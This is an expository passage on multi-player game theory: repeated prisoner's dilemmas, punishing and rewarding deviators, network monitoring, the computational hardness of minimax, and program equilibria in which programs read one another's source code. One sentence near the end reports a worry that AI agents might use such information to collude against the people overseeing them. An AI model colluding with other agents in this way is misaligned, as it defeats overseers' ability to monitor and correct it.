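The first two rounds are the same as under strict tit for tat, but in round 3 player 1 accepts her punishment instead of retaliating. Player 2 remembers that player 3 cooperated in round 1 and defected only after player 1 had, so she doesn't treat player 3's defection as a new offence. Because of the mistake, each player gets 5 instead of 6 over the first two rounds.

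If the other two had been unconditional cooperators, player 1 would have noticed that nobody punished her and then defected every second round, averaging 3.5 against their 2.5. Exploiting unconditional cooperators is unattractive in a strategy meant to protect cooperation, but Murase and Baek include this feature deliberately to keep them from spreading.

A complete description of such a strategy lists a move for each of 512 histories. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (Murase and Baek, 2019) shows that one such strategy can be described with only ten internal states, if the description leaves out what happens after further errors. These states have natural interpretations, such as trusting both other players, distrusting one of them, or having to make up for one's own defection.

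### More than three players

Searching for strategies quickly becomes impossible as groups grow. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, therefore constructed a strategy directly for any number of players. It relies on counting defections. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gets 2 units more in that round than anyone who cooperates, so players who have defected the same number of times have earned the same amount.

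After a mistake, each player counts defections since the last round of full cooperation. A player defects if she has defected less often than somebody else, and otherwise cooperates. Suppose player 1 defects by mistake, and in the next round player 3 punishes her but player 2 mistakenly doesn't. Players 1 and 3 have now defected once each and player 2 hasn't defected, so player 2 alone defects in the following round. The counts are then equal, so all three cooperate again.

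Players defect if the counts get too far apart or the last round of full cooperation is too long ago to remember. They resume cooperating only after a round in which all but one of them cooperated. The strategy needs a memory of 2*n* − 1 rounds, which is five for three players. Murase and Baek calculated that, with one mistake per 10,000 moves, groups of two, three and four would fully cooperate 99.9%, 99.7% and 97.8% of the time.

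They conclude that the dilemma is solved in this sense for any number of players, but the solution depends on mistakes being very rare. They acknowledge that a fixed error rate may limit the size of the group. They calculate the chance of escaping from full defection as *n*ε^(*n* − 1) per round. At an error rate of 1%, three players escape after about 3,300 rounds on average, but ten players would need about 10¹⁷, so a large group that fell into full defection would in practice stay there.

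### Who did it?

All of these strategies assume that the players usually agree about what happened. The strategies can recover from occasional misperceptions, but frequent ones are harder to handle because each side may honestly believe that the other defected first. *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors* (Boyd and Mathew, 2021) proposes that the players take such disputes to a third party.

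In a three-player game, one player may not have seen enough to tell which of the other two deviated. *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Laclau, 2012) studies games on a network in which a player's payoff depends only on her own action and those of her neighbours. Players see only their own payoffs but can send messages to anyone. When a player's payoff changes unexpectedly, she knows that a neighbour deviated, but not which one.

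Laclau proved that the folk theorem holds for all the games she considers if and only if no two players have the same neighbours, not counting each other. Under this condition, if player 1 suspects players 2 and 3, a fourth player is a neighbour of only one of them and can say whether that one deviated. That player might lie, so the equilibrium also requires deviators to confess. If only one player could have noticed the deviation and the suspect denies her accusation, the others punish both of them.

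A three-player game has no fourth player who could help identify the defector when two players accuse each other. This matters little in the three-player prisoner's dilemma, because the only punishment falls on everyone. In the transfer game, it rules out full cooperation if player 1 sees only her own payoff. Suppose her payoff drops from 6 to 3. Players 2 and 3 accuse each other, and the defector behaves from then on as if she were innocent, so player 1 must respond the same way whichever of them defected. Her transfers only move units between the two suspects, whose payoffs add up to at least 12 in every round, so at least one of them averages 6 or more afterwards. That player could have defected, kept the extra 5 units and lost nothing later, however patient she was. Laclau uses the same kind of game to prove that her condition is necessary.

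Seeing actions instead of payoffs makes identification easier, but the news still has to travel. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025), Benso assumes that players see only their neighbours' moves and can talk only to their neighbours. The folk theorem then holds if and only if the network stays connected when any one player is removed.[^removed]

Three players who all see one another meet this condition, but three players in a line do not, because the middle player controls all the information that passes between the other two.

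Suppose four players form a ring and player 1 defects. Players 2 and 4 see this, but player 3, on the far side, has to hear about it from them. In Benso's protocol, every message carries a fresh random number. If a player sends a false report, a neighbour who recognises it as false sends a warning round the ring in the other direction and quotes the report's number. Only someone who received the report could know that number, so nobody can forge a warning. Player 3 believes a report only if the same neighbour repeats it often enough and no valid warning arrives.

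Everyone learns who deviated within 6 rounds in a ring of four players and within 120 in a ring of ten. The players then hold the deviator to her minimax value for a time and afterwards reward those who punished her. Players have to be more patient because of the delay. The protocol assumes that no more than one player deviates or lies in any round, and Benso leaves open what happens when several do so together.

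### Large groups with limited information

In a large group, a public signal can carry too little information even if everyone receives it. Consider a signal that shows only whether anybody defected. If nobody makes mistakes, this signal can support cooperation in a group of any size. But if each player defects by mistake 1% of the time, someone defects in 3% of rounds in a group of three, in 63% of rounds in a group of 100, and in almost every round in a group of 1,000, where one more defection hardly ever changes the signal.

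*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) gives a general limit on cooperation of this kind. It measures the information in a signal by its channel capacity, *C*, the most the signal can reveal on average about what the players did. If (1 − δ)*N*/*C* is large, where *N* is the number of players and δ is their discount factor, then in every equilibrium most players do roughly what would be best for them in a single round. For a given level of patience, sustaining cooperation in larger groups therefore requires information to grow in proportion to the number of players. It does so when there is a separate record for each player, but not when the signal is a market price or the total catch from a fishery.

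Players also need to know whom the information is about. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020), Sugaya and Wolitzky consider anonymous players, some of whom may always take the same action. Under a fairly mild condition on how many such players there might be, cooperation is impossible when randomly matched pairs play a prisoner's dilemma.

Strategies that punish everyone together, such as grim trigger and All-or-None, work especially badly in large groups. To avoid constant punishment, a large group has to tolerate the usual number of accidents and punish only when defections exceed some limit. But one player's defection is then very unlikely to push the total over the limit. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that collective punishment can support cooperation only if the players' patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), grows almost exponentially with the size of the group.

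Targeted punishment needs far less patience, even when information is scarce. Checking a few randomly chosen players each round and punishing those who defected is enough, and Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no other method that uses the same amount of information can do much better. Their example is Quebec's maple syrup cartel, which has more than 7,000 producers. The cartel monitors each member's sales and can impound the syrup of those who break its rules, so it doesn't have to threaten every member with a price war.

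[^removed]: Graph theorists call such a network 2-connected.

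## How two players can punish a third

Punishing only those who defect takes less patience than punishing everyone, but when one of three players defects, only the other two can carry out the punishment. They may have to coordinate without letting the defector know what they will do next, and each of them needs a reason to take part.

### One coin or two

*Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) uses a three-person version of matching pennies to explain why coordination matters. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 3 loses 1 unit if all three coins match and otherwise gets 0. Players 1 and 2 want her to lose as much as possible.

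If the two punishers always showed heads, player 3 would show tails and lose nothing, so they have to be unpredictable. If each tosses a fair coin, both coins land heads a quarter of the time and both land tails a quarter of the time, so player 3 loses 1 unit with probability 1/4 whatever she shows. In half of the rounds the punishers' coins differ, and she loses nothing.

Biased coins are no better. If the punishers show heads with probabilities *p* and *q*, player 3 can choose between losing with probability *pq* and losing with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The product of these probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4.

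The punishers do twice as much damage if they toss a single coin that only they can see and both show the side it lands on.

| | Two separate coins | One shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| Both punishers show heads | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both punishers show tails | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| They show different sides | 1/2 | 0 |
| Player 3's expected payoff | −1/4 | −1/2 |

Player 3's minimax value is therefore −1/4. Her correlated minimax value, where the punishers can coordinate their random choices, is −1/2. They can't push her any lower, because by tossing a coin she can ensure that she matches them at most half the time.

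The gap affects which agreements the players can sustain. If an agreement gave player 3 an average of −0.4 a round, she would gain by breaking it if her two punishers used separate coins, but lose if they shared one. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma and the transfer game, the two values are the same because the worst punishment is a fixed action that needs no coin.

The shared coin also has to be hidden from player 3, because if she saw it land heads, she would show tails and lose nothing. The shared randomness that Cooper and colleagues give their programs doesn't help punishers in this way, because a deviator's program can read it too.

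Repeating the game does not give the punishers a secret coin, because player 3 also sees the earlier rounds. Given everything she has seen, their next moves are independent, so her minimax value stays at −1/4 however long the game lasts. If her memory is limited, however, the punishers can coordinate using earlier rounds that she has forgotten. Bavly and Peretz prove that the amount of coordination the punishers can achieve this way is at most proportional to the ratio of their memory to hers, so they can coordinate very little against a player who remembers far more than they do.

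### Paying the punishers

The permanent punishment in the basic folk theorem is enough for a Nash equilibrium even if it hurts the punishers, because nobody deviates and so the punishment is never carried out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter, because the strategies must still be in equilibrium after every possible sequence of moves, including those in which a player has just broken the agreement.

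Permanent punishment meets this standard in both running games, but only just in the transfer game, where player 1 is indifferent between punishing and doing nothing. If she had to pay a fee of 1 unit for each transfer, she would get −1 in every round in which she and player 3 punish player 2, and she could get 0 by stopping. Player 2 would then have no reason to fear the threat.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) give a simple solution for two players in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. After a deviation, both players minimax each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreement. If either stops too early, the punishment restarts, so refusing to punish only delays the return to cooperation.

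The same method works in the three-player prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection holds all three players to their minimax values at once. In many other three-player games, no combination of actions does this. In the transfer game, for example, player 1 would have to take from both player 2 and player 3 in the same round.

Earlier theorists had relied on an endless chain of punishments, in which anyone who fails to punish is punished in turn. If punishing hurts the punisher more than the target, each punishment has to be longer than the one before. Players who don't discount the future can be threatened with punishments of any length. Players who do discount it hardly care about very distant losses, and Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the chain fails for this reason at every discount factor below 1.

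Their own solution for three or more players is to reward the punishers afterwards:

1. Everyone keeps to the agreement until one player deviates.
2. The others hold her to her minimax value for long enough to wipe out her gain.
3. Play then moves to a permanent arrangement that gives each punisher slightly more than she would get if she had been the last to deviate.

Anyone who deviates during the second or third step becomes the new target, and the second step starts again.

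In the transfer game with a fee, for example, suppose each punishment lasts ten rounds. Afterwards, the players fully cooperate in nine rounds out of ten on average, and a public random draw decides when they make an exception. What they do in those exceptional rounds depends on who deviated last.

| Last to deviate | Exception in a tenth of the rounds | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
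| Player 1 | 2 and 3 both defect | 5.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Player 2 | 1 takes from 2 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Player 3 | 1 takes from 3 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 5.7 |

Each player's average payoff is lowest in the row for her own deviation. If player 1 refuses to punish player 2, she saves at most 10 units in fees. But she then becomes the target, and once her punishment is over she gets 5.4 a round instead of 5.9 for the rest of the game. However small this difference is, it outweighs the fees if she is patient enough. With these numbers, a discount factor of 0.95 is enough to deter all three players from deviating.

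The folk theorems show only that some discount factor below 1 is enough, but it matters how much patience a scheme requires. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019) point out in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* that repetition explains cooperation much more plausibly if it requires a discount factor of 0.7 than if it requires 0.9999.

Sometimes the punishers have to randomise, as in matching pennies. The others can see whether a punisher showed heads, but not whether she tossed a fair coin to decide, and she may prefer one side. Fudenberg and Maskin deal with this by making her later reward depend on which side she showed, so that she has no preference between them.

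Their players also ignore any round in which several players deviate at once, so in the transfer game, players 2 and 3 could defect together in every round without ever being punished.

### Players who can't be punished separately

Rewarding the punishers without rewarding the deviator is possible only if the players' payoffs do not always rise and fall together. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore assume full dimensionality, which means that if we plot every feasible combination of the three players' payoffs as a point in space, the points fill a solid body rather than a plane or a line. Any one player's payoff can then be raised or lowered slightly without changing the other two.

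They also give an example in which the folk theorem fails without this condition. Three players each choose heads or tails. If all three choices match, everyone gets 1, and otherwise everyone gets 0. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different sides, so her minimax value is 0. No subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are, whereas the folk theorem would let patient players sustain any average payoff above 0.

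The proof is short. Whatever probabilities the players use, at least two of them must lean the same way, or at least not lean the other way. The remaining player can side with them and get at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 in that round. Let *w* be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. After this deviation the others can't give her less than *w* from the next round onwards, so the equilibrium must already have been worth at least

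$$(1-\delta)\,\tfrac{1}{4} + \delta\,w.$$

This has to hold for the worst equilibrium too, so *w* is at least 1/4.

The players can't punish one player without punishing themselves equally. To make a punisher do her part, the others would have to threaten her with something worse than what the deviator is already getting, and that would hurt the deviator and themselves just as much.

This is an extreme case. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) show in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* that full dimensionality is a stronger condition than necessary. It is enough that no two players have equivalent payoffs. Two players' payoffs are equivalent if multiplying one player's by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other's. Two such players rank all outcomes and gambles in the same way.

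In the original transfer game, which has no fee, the payoffs lie in a plane because player 1's payoff fixes the sum of the other two. That sum is 12 if she gets 6, 14 if she gets 3 and 16 if she gets 0, and her transfers don't affect it. After player 2 deviates, the players can't give both player 1 and player 3 a bonus while leaving player 2's payoff unchanged, because raising player 1's payoff lowers the sum of the other two. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem therefore doesn't cover this game.

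But no two players in the game have equivalent payoffs, so the theorem of Abreu and colleagues applies. It requires only one arrangement per player, and each player must do worse in her own arrangement than in any of the others'. Without the fee, the arrangements in the table above still have this property, and the only change is that player 1's 5.9 becomes 6.

Players with equivalent payoffs can still be punished if some combination of actions holds all of them to their minimax payoffs at the same time.[^observe] No such combination exists in the example with three coins, because two of the three players always show the same side and the third can match them. The prisoner's dilemma needs no extra condition, because it is symmetric and mutual defection holds every player to their minimax payoff.

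Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, worked out what happens in the remaining games. His answer was to replace the minimax value with an effective minimax value, which Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, define as

$$v_i^* = \min_{a} \; \max_{k \in N(i)} \; \max_{a_k} \; u_i(a_k, a_{-k}).$$

Here *N*(*i*) is the group of players whose payoffs are equivalent to player *i*'s, including herself, and $a$ is a choice of strategies for all the players. In the inner part of the formula, one member of the group departs from those strategies, and it is the member who can raise the group's payoffs the most by doing so. The effective minimax value is the lowest payoff to which the group can be held despite that departure. It is never below the ordinary minimax value, and equals it for a player whose payoffs are equivalent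 to nobody else's. In the example with three coins, the effective minimax value is 1/4 and the ordinary one is 0.

Wen proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above these values, and that no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives anyone less. A player is harder to punish if someone else shares her interests, because that person gains by rescuing her. This can shield a defector, but it also protects the group from some bad outcomes.

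### How hard it is to find a threat

Everything so far assumes that the players know how to minimax a deviator. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) argue in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that in games with three or more players, the players may have no practical way to find out how.

Their proof that minimax values are hard to compute uses a map-colouring puzzle. The puzzle is whether a network of *n* points, some of them joined by lines, can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. No efficient method is known for solving this in general. In the game, players 1 and 2 each name a point and a colour. Player 3 wins 1 unit if she guesses a point that one of them named. She also wins if they contradict each other, either by giving one point two colours or by giving two joined points the same colour.

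If a valid colouring exists, players 1 and 2 can each pick a point at random and name its colour in that colouring. They never contradict each other, and player 3 wins with probability 1/*n*. If no valid colouring exists, they can't avoid contradictions without making their points easier to guess, so player 3 can always win with probability slightly above 1/*n*. Anyone who could calculate her minimax value precisely enough could therefore solve the colouring puzzle.

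This alone doesn't prove that equilibria of repeated games are hard to find, because the players might not need minimax punishments. They could, for example, play an equilibrium of the single game in every round. Borgs and colleagues rule out any general shortcut with a second construction, in which they add a kibitzer (an onlooker who offers unwanted advice) to an arbitrary two-player game. The kibitzer names one of the players and suggests a different action. If that action would have earned the player more, she pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have earned her less, the kibitzer pays her. These are the only payments in the new game.

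Each of the three players can guarantee an average payment of at least 0, and the payments always add up to 0, so in equilibrium everyone gets exactly 0. But the kibitzer can make a profit whenever one of the other two players could have done better with another action. To prevent this, those two players have to play an equilibrium of the original game in every round. A method for finding equilibria of repeated three-player games would therefore also find equilibria of ordinary two-player games, a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient general solution. Finding approximate equilibria is just as hard.

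An efficient method does exist for repeated games with only two players. The difficulty begins with three players, but the proof uses an unusual game in which one player's gain is another's loss, so players gain nothing by cooperating and have no use for threats. The proof still holds when Borgs and colleagues add small gains from cooperation. However, the result is about the hardest games, and players who want to cooperate may well face an easier one. Borgs and colleagues also describe an efficient way to approximate minimax values when there are few actions and each player cares only about how many of the others choose each one, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

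Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof but question the conclusion. If it matters that equilibria are hard to compute, this is presumably because the players have limited computing power. But then a deviator has limited computing power too, and her punishers can exploit that. Halpern and colleagues also let players remember private information from earlier rounds, and assume that public-key encryption is secure, meaning that anyone can encode a message with a published key but only the owner of the matching secret key can read it.

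In their equilibrium, the players repeat an agreed cycle of actions until someone deviates. The two punishers then need to share coin tosses that the deviator doesn't know. They have no private channel, so they communicate through their moves in the game. In three-person matching pennies, player 1 could send a public key by showing heads for each 1 and tails for each 0. Player 2 would choose a random number, encrypt it with that key and send it back in the same way. Both can then use the number to calculate the same long sequence of apparently random coin tosses, and they show the next side in the sequence each round.

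Player 3 has seen every move, which gives her enough information to work out the sequence. With unlimited computing power she could do so, and her minimax value would be −1/4. But she can't break the encryption, so the punishers hold her very close to −1/2.

Coordination also makes the punishment easier to compute. In the colouring game, the hard part was choosing two separate random strategies that work well together. Punishers who coordinate need only one joint strategy, which a computer can find by linear programming, as it can for a single punisher. Halpern and colleagues prove that players of this kind can compute an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game in a reasonable time, as long as they are patient enough that the rounds spent exchanging keys matter little.

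They also make the threat credible by limiting the length of the punishment, as Fudenberg and Maskin did. In this version, the punishers must also change keys often enough that knowing one isn't worth much. Once a key is public, there is always some program with the matching secret key built in, even if nobody knows how to find it, and a player with that program would otherwise gain by deviating.

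The objection and the reply are compatible because they make different assumptions about the players. Neither matters much for the two running games, where the worst punishments are obvious.

In larger games, the lower the payoff to which punishers can hold a player, the lower the payoff she may have to accept in equilibrium.

### Threats that keep things bad

A folk theorem applies to all feasible and individually rational payoffs, including terrible ones. Jessica Taylor's *Hell is game theory folk theorems* illustrates this with 100 prisoners who each control a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials, and everyone wants it as low as possible. Yet they all set their dials to 99 in every round. If anyone chooses a lower number, everyone sets their dial to 100 in the next round.

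A prisoner who turns her dial down to 30 lowers the temperature from 99 to 98.31 for one round. In the next round it rises to 100, so she gains 0.69 degrees and then loses 1. If she keeps her dial at 30 permanently, the others keep theirs at 100, and the temperature stays at 99.3. Either way, she does better to leave her dial at 99 if she is reasonably patient.

The threat is also credible. A prisoner who refuses to join in the punishment makes that round 0.7 degrees cooler, but she causes another round at 100 degrees instead of 99. She has no reason to refuse if the discount factor is at least 0.7. Identical payoffs protected the players in the three-coin example, but they don't protect the prisoners, because setting every dial to 100 minimaxes everyone at once.

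With three prisoners, the outcome can't be nearly as bad. If one of them turns her dial to 30, the temperature is at most 230/3, or about 76.7 degrees, even if the other two respond with 100, so no equilibrium can keep the average above that. But the three could still be stuck at 70. If one of them turned her dial down to 30, that round would cool to about 56.7 degrees, but the next would be at 100. This threat is credible if the discount factor is at least 7/9.

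A reader of Taylor's post objects that the equilibrium at 99 is brittle. If a second prisoner notices the first one's deviation and joins her, the two can keep the temperature at 98.6 whatever the others do, which is better than 99.

| Prisoners who set 30 while the rest set 100 | Temperature with 100 prisoners | Temperature with 3 prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.3 | 76.7 |
| Two | 98.6 | 53.3 |
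| Three | 97.9 | 30 |

*Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a reply to the post, argues that a lower temperature would be more robust. The table supports this. At 98 degrees, two rebels among 100 prisoners would only make themselves worse off, but two among three can escape any temperature above 53.3 degrees. Small groups are less at risk of being stuck with a bad outcome because each member has more influence over it and needs fewer allies to change it. The reply also predicts that people whose interests coincide so completely will cooperate in practice, which seems right, since the folk theorem doesn't predict bad outcomes any more than good ones.

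A character in Taylor's post suggests that adding a punishment option to the prisoner's dilemma makes more bad equilibria possible but no more good ones, because mutual cooperation was already an equilibrium without it.

Suppose players in a three-player prisoner's dilemma can pay 1 unit to fine someone 4. Two players can then defect and both fine the third, which lowers her minimax value from 2 to −6. If everyone defects and fines the player to her left, each gets 2 − 1 − 4 = −3 a round. A player who stopped fining would save 1 unit, but if the others responded by holding her to −6, she would lose 3 units in every later round. If the same threat applies to anyone who fails to punish, this pointless fining is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for any discount factor of at least 1/4.

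The second half is true only of very patient players. Full cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 1/2 without fines, but only 1/8 with them. The option to punish therefore makes cooperation possible for players whose patience lies in between.

In the transfer game, the claim fails even for perfectly patient players. Without player 1's transfers, players 2 and 3 could each guarantee themselves 8 units by defecting, so their minimax values would be 8 instead of 5. Full cooperation gives each of them only 6, so no threat could sustain it. With the transfers, full cooperation is an equilibrium, and it raises the group's total from 16 to 18.

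This equilibrium is better for player 1, who gets 6 instead of 0, and worse for players 2 and 3, who get 6 each instead of 8. Some such loss is unavoidable if the players are patient. If an outcome was already feasible and becomes sustainable only because punishments are harsher, it must give some player less than her old minimax value, since otherwise the players could have sustained it before.

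The transfers can also support outcomes other than full cooperation. Suppose that players 2 and 3 always cooperate, but player 1 takes 3 units from player 2 and gives them to player 3 in three rounds out of ten. Player 2 then averages 5.1 and player 3 averages 6.9. If player 2 defected, the others would hold her to 5 in the long run, so she does better to keep cooperating if she is patient enough.

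[^observe]: This is exactly true if players can observe one another's mixed strategies. Abreu and colleagues note that it may not be enough if players see only the resulting actions.

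## Programs that compare each other's source code

Players can carry out the threats described so far only if the game has later rounds. Players who meet only once can instead let their actions depend on one another's source code. In a program game, each player submits a program without seeing the others' programs. Each program then receives the source code of all the others as input and outputs an action, possibly at random. The players receive the payoffs that the original game assigns to those actions.

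The programs $p_1, \dots, p_n$ form a program equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every other program $p_i'$ that she could submit,

$$U_i(p_1, \dots, p_i, \dots, p_n) \;\ge\; U_i(p_1, \dots, p_i', \dots, p_n),$$

where $U_i$ is her expected payoff. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. When a player changes her program, however, the others' actions may change too, because their programs read hers.

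The game is well defined only if every program produces an action. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses a simple programming language without loops, so no program can run forever, and gives a very low payoff to anyone who submits a faulty program. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), such a model can also represent commitments that aren't software, such as company bylaws and constitutions.

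### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium", but the idea is older. Preston McAfee studied it in 1984, followed by Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. As *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out, all four describe the same program for the two-player prisoner's dilemma:

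> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

Later authors call this program CliqueBot. In the version of the game described earlier, two players who submit it get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

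Rubinstein compares three reasons a player might give for cooperating. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent does" doesn't determine what two such players will do. "I cooperate because otherwise my opponent would defect" requires each player to know how the other's intentions depend on her own action. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" avoids both problems, because a program can check whether two programs have the same source code without first predicting what either will do.

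It is less obvious how a program can recognise a copy of itself if nobody gives it its own text. It can't contain a complete copy of itself, since the whole program would be longer than the copy. Rubinstein, following Howard, gets around this with four commands:

1. Write down the text of commands 2, 3 and 4.
2. Check that the other program has four commands and that its last three match this text.
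3. Check that the other program's first command is an instruction to write down the same text.
4. Cooperate if both checks succeed, and otherwise defect.

Tennenholtz avoids the problem by letting every program refer directly to its own text.

### One program for three players

CliqueBot extends to the three-player prisoner's dilemma. Each program cooperates if all three texts are identical and defects otherwise. A player who submits a different program faces two defectors and gets a payoff of at most 2 instead of 3.

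The transfer game needs something more elaborate, because the players have different actions and player 1 has to know whom to punish. Tennenholtz's solution is a single text that contains everybody's instructions. All the players submit this text, and each copy looks up the number of the player who submitted it. For the transfer game, the program starts by storing nine actions:

| | Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Player 3's action |
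|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed actions | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Punishment of player 1 | – | Defect | Defect |
| Punishment of player 2 | P2 | – | Defect |
| Punishment of player 3 | P3 | Defect | – |

It then runs through four lines:

1. If this copy doesn't belong to player 1, compare player 1's program with this one. If they differ, carry out this player's part in punishing player 1, and stop.
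2. If this copy doesn't belong to player 2, do the same with player 2's program.
3. If this copy doesn't belong to player 3, do the same with player 3's program.
4. Carry out this player's agreed action, and stop.

If all three players submit this program, every comparison succeeds, so every copy reaches line 4 and the players get 6 each. If player 2 submits a different program, player 1's copy finds the difference at line 2 and plays P2. Player 3's copy first checks player 1's program, which matches, then finds the same difference at line 2 and defects. Player 2's new program can still play either of her actions, and so can player 3's if she deviates instead.

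| Programs submitted | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three submit the agreed program | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Player 2 submits one that defects | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Player 2 submits a different one that cooperates | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| Player 3 submits one that defects | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| Player 3 submits a different one that cooperates | 3 | 14 | 0 |

Players 2 and 3 can therefore get at most 5 by changing their programs, and randomising would only give them an average of the two results. Player 1 has no reason to change her program either, because players 2 and 3 would then both defect and she would get 0 whatever her new program did.

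### The theorem

Tennenholtz proves that players can obtain a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. These are the same conditions as in the folk theorem for repeated games, but here the players play the game only once.

The conditions are sufficient because a single program, submitted by every player, can enforce any strategies that give each player at least her minimax value. The program stores these as the agreed strategies. For each player, it also stores strategies, possibly mixed, with which the others can hold her to her minimax value. If everyone submits this program, they all play the agreed strategies. If one player submits a different text, each of the others' copies finds exactly one text that differs from its own and carries out its part in punishing her. Whatever her program does, she gets at most her minimax value, which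 is no more than she would have had without deviating.

Tennenholtz doesn't explain why the conditions are also necessary, but this follows from the limits of his language. A program can check whether two players' programs are identical, but it can't examine their contents. If a player submits a program that differs from everyone else's, the others' programs therefore respond in the same way whatever it contains. She can choose one that plays a best response to their strategies, which gives her at least her minimax value, so no equilibrium can give her less.

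### What the players no longer need

In the repeated transfer game, player 2 could collect 11 units before anyone responded, so the threat deterred her only if her discount factor was at least 5/6. In the program game, the response comes in the same round, so she never gets the 11 units, and it doesn't matter how patient she is.

The players also don't have to work out who defected first. If player 2's program defects and player 3's program defects to punish her, player 3's program is still an exact copy of the agreed text, so player 1's copy takes from player 2.

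The punishers also don't need a reward, even if player 1 has to pay a fee of 1 unit for each transfer, because the program she submitted already makes the transfer. If she had left that instruction out, her program would have differed from the others, and the other players would have held her to a payoff of 0. In equilibrium nobody deviates, so she never pays the fee.

### One extra space

The comparison is so strict that a harmless change counts as a deviation. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) reports that Howard had already noticed that adding a few spaces to a program would make it a different "type" of player.

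With three players, the punishment can also fall on the wrong player. Suppose player 1 accidentally adds a space to the agreed program for the transfer game. Players 2 and 3 defect to punish her. But her program also compares texts, and the first one that differs from its own is player 2's, so it plays P2. The players get 0, 5 and 11. Although player 2 copied the agreed text perfectly, she gets as little as if she had deviated. The payoffs are the same if all three texts differ slightly from one another.

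Cooper and colleagues call these equilibria "extremely fragile" because two groups of programmers could each invent CliqueBot but write it slightly differently, and their programs would then defect against each other.

Players who copy a program carefully still have to agree on which one to copy, and they may prefer different ones. Player 3 would prefer the unequal arrangement described earlier, in which player 1 takes from player 2 three times in ten even if nobody deviates. A program that uses this arrangement is also an equilibrium if everyone submits it. But if player 3 submits that version while the others submit the original, she gets 5. In larger games, whoever writes the program will also find the minimax strategies hard to compute.

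The programs also need access to one another's exact text. Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when each program receives only partial information about the other. If the programs receive none, the game is the same as the original. In their experiments with the two-player prisoner's dilemma, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. They worry that AI agents might use such information to collude against the people overseeing them.

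The theorem has two further restrictions. The first is that the programs randomise independently. This makes no difference in the two running games, but it does in the Battle of the Sexes, a game that Rubinstein uses. Two players each choose *a* or *b*. If both choose *a*, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose *b*, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. Otherwise both get 0. If they tossed one coin to decide between both choosing *a* and both choosing *b*, they would average 1.5 each. If they randomise separately, the best equal payoffs they can reach average 0.75 each. They could take turns if the game were repeated, but not if they play it only once.

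The other restriction is that only one player deviates. If players 2 and 3 both submit programs that always defect in the transfer game, player 1's copy stops comparing at the first difference and punishes player 2, while player 3 gets 11.

### Charging for computation time

In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) lets players submit any program, including ones that run forever. He discourages long calculations by multiplying a player's payoff by δ, a number slightly below 1, for each step her program takes. He suggests a value of about 1 − 10⁻¹², so a billion steps would reduce her payoff by about 0.1%. If her program never produces an action, she gets 0. If her opponent's program does stop, he gets the highest payoff his action could have earned, so she can't hurt him by stalling.

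Fortnow's programs also begin by comparing texts. But if a player's program differs from the agreed one, the other program runs it to determine its action, then picks the response that is worst for that player. This can be a harsher punishment than Tennenholtz's. Suppose that two players each show heads or tails, and that player 2 gets 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. She could normally expect to get 1/2 by tossing her coin. But programs in Fortnow's model can't randomise, so player 1's program can run player 2's and match its choice, which leaves her with 0.

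His programs can also coordinate their random choices, by a method similar to one Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet had developed for commitments in general. Each player puts a random string of bits into her program, where the comparison ignores it. In the Battle of the Sexes, one bit each is enough. Both programs choose *a* if the two bits are equal and *b* if they differ. If either player picks her bit by tossing a fair coin, the bits are equal half the time, whatever the other player picks. With δ close enough to 1, this gives each player nearly 1.5.

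Fortnow proves a folk theorem for this model. Suppose each player could in principle do better than the payoff she can guarantee with a fixed action. Then players can come as close as they like to any payoffs that some joint random choice yields and that give each of them at least her guarantee. Without this condition, even a tiny penalty for computation can ruin an agreement. For example, if a player gets 1 from the agreement and could get 1 from a fixed action, she does better to submit a program that takes that action immediately, without the comparison.

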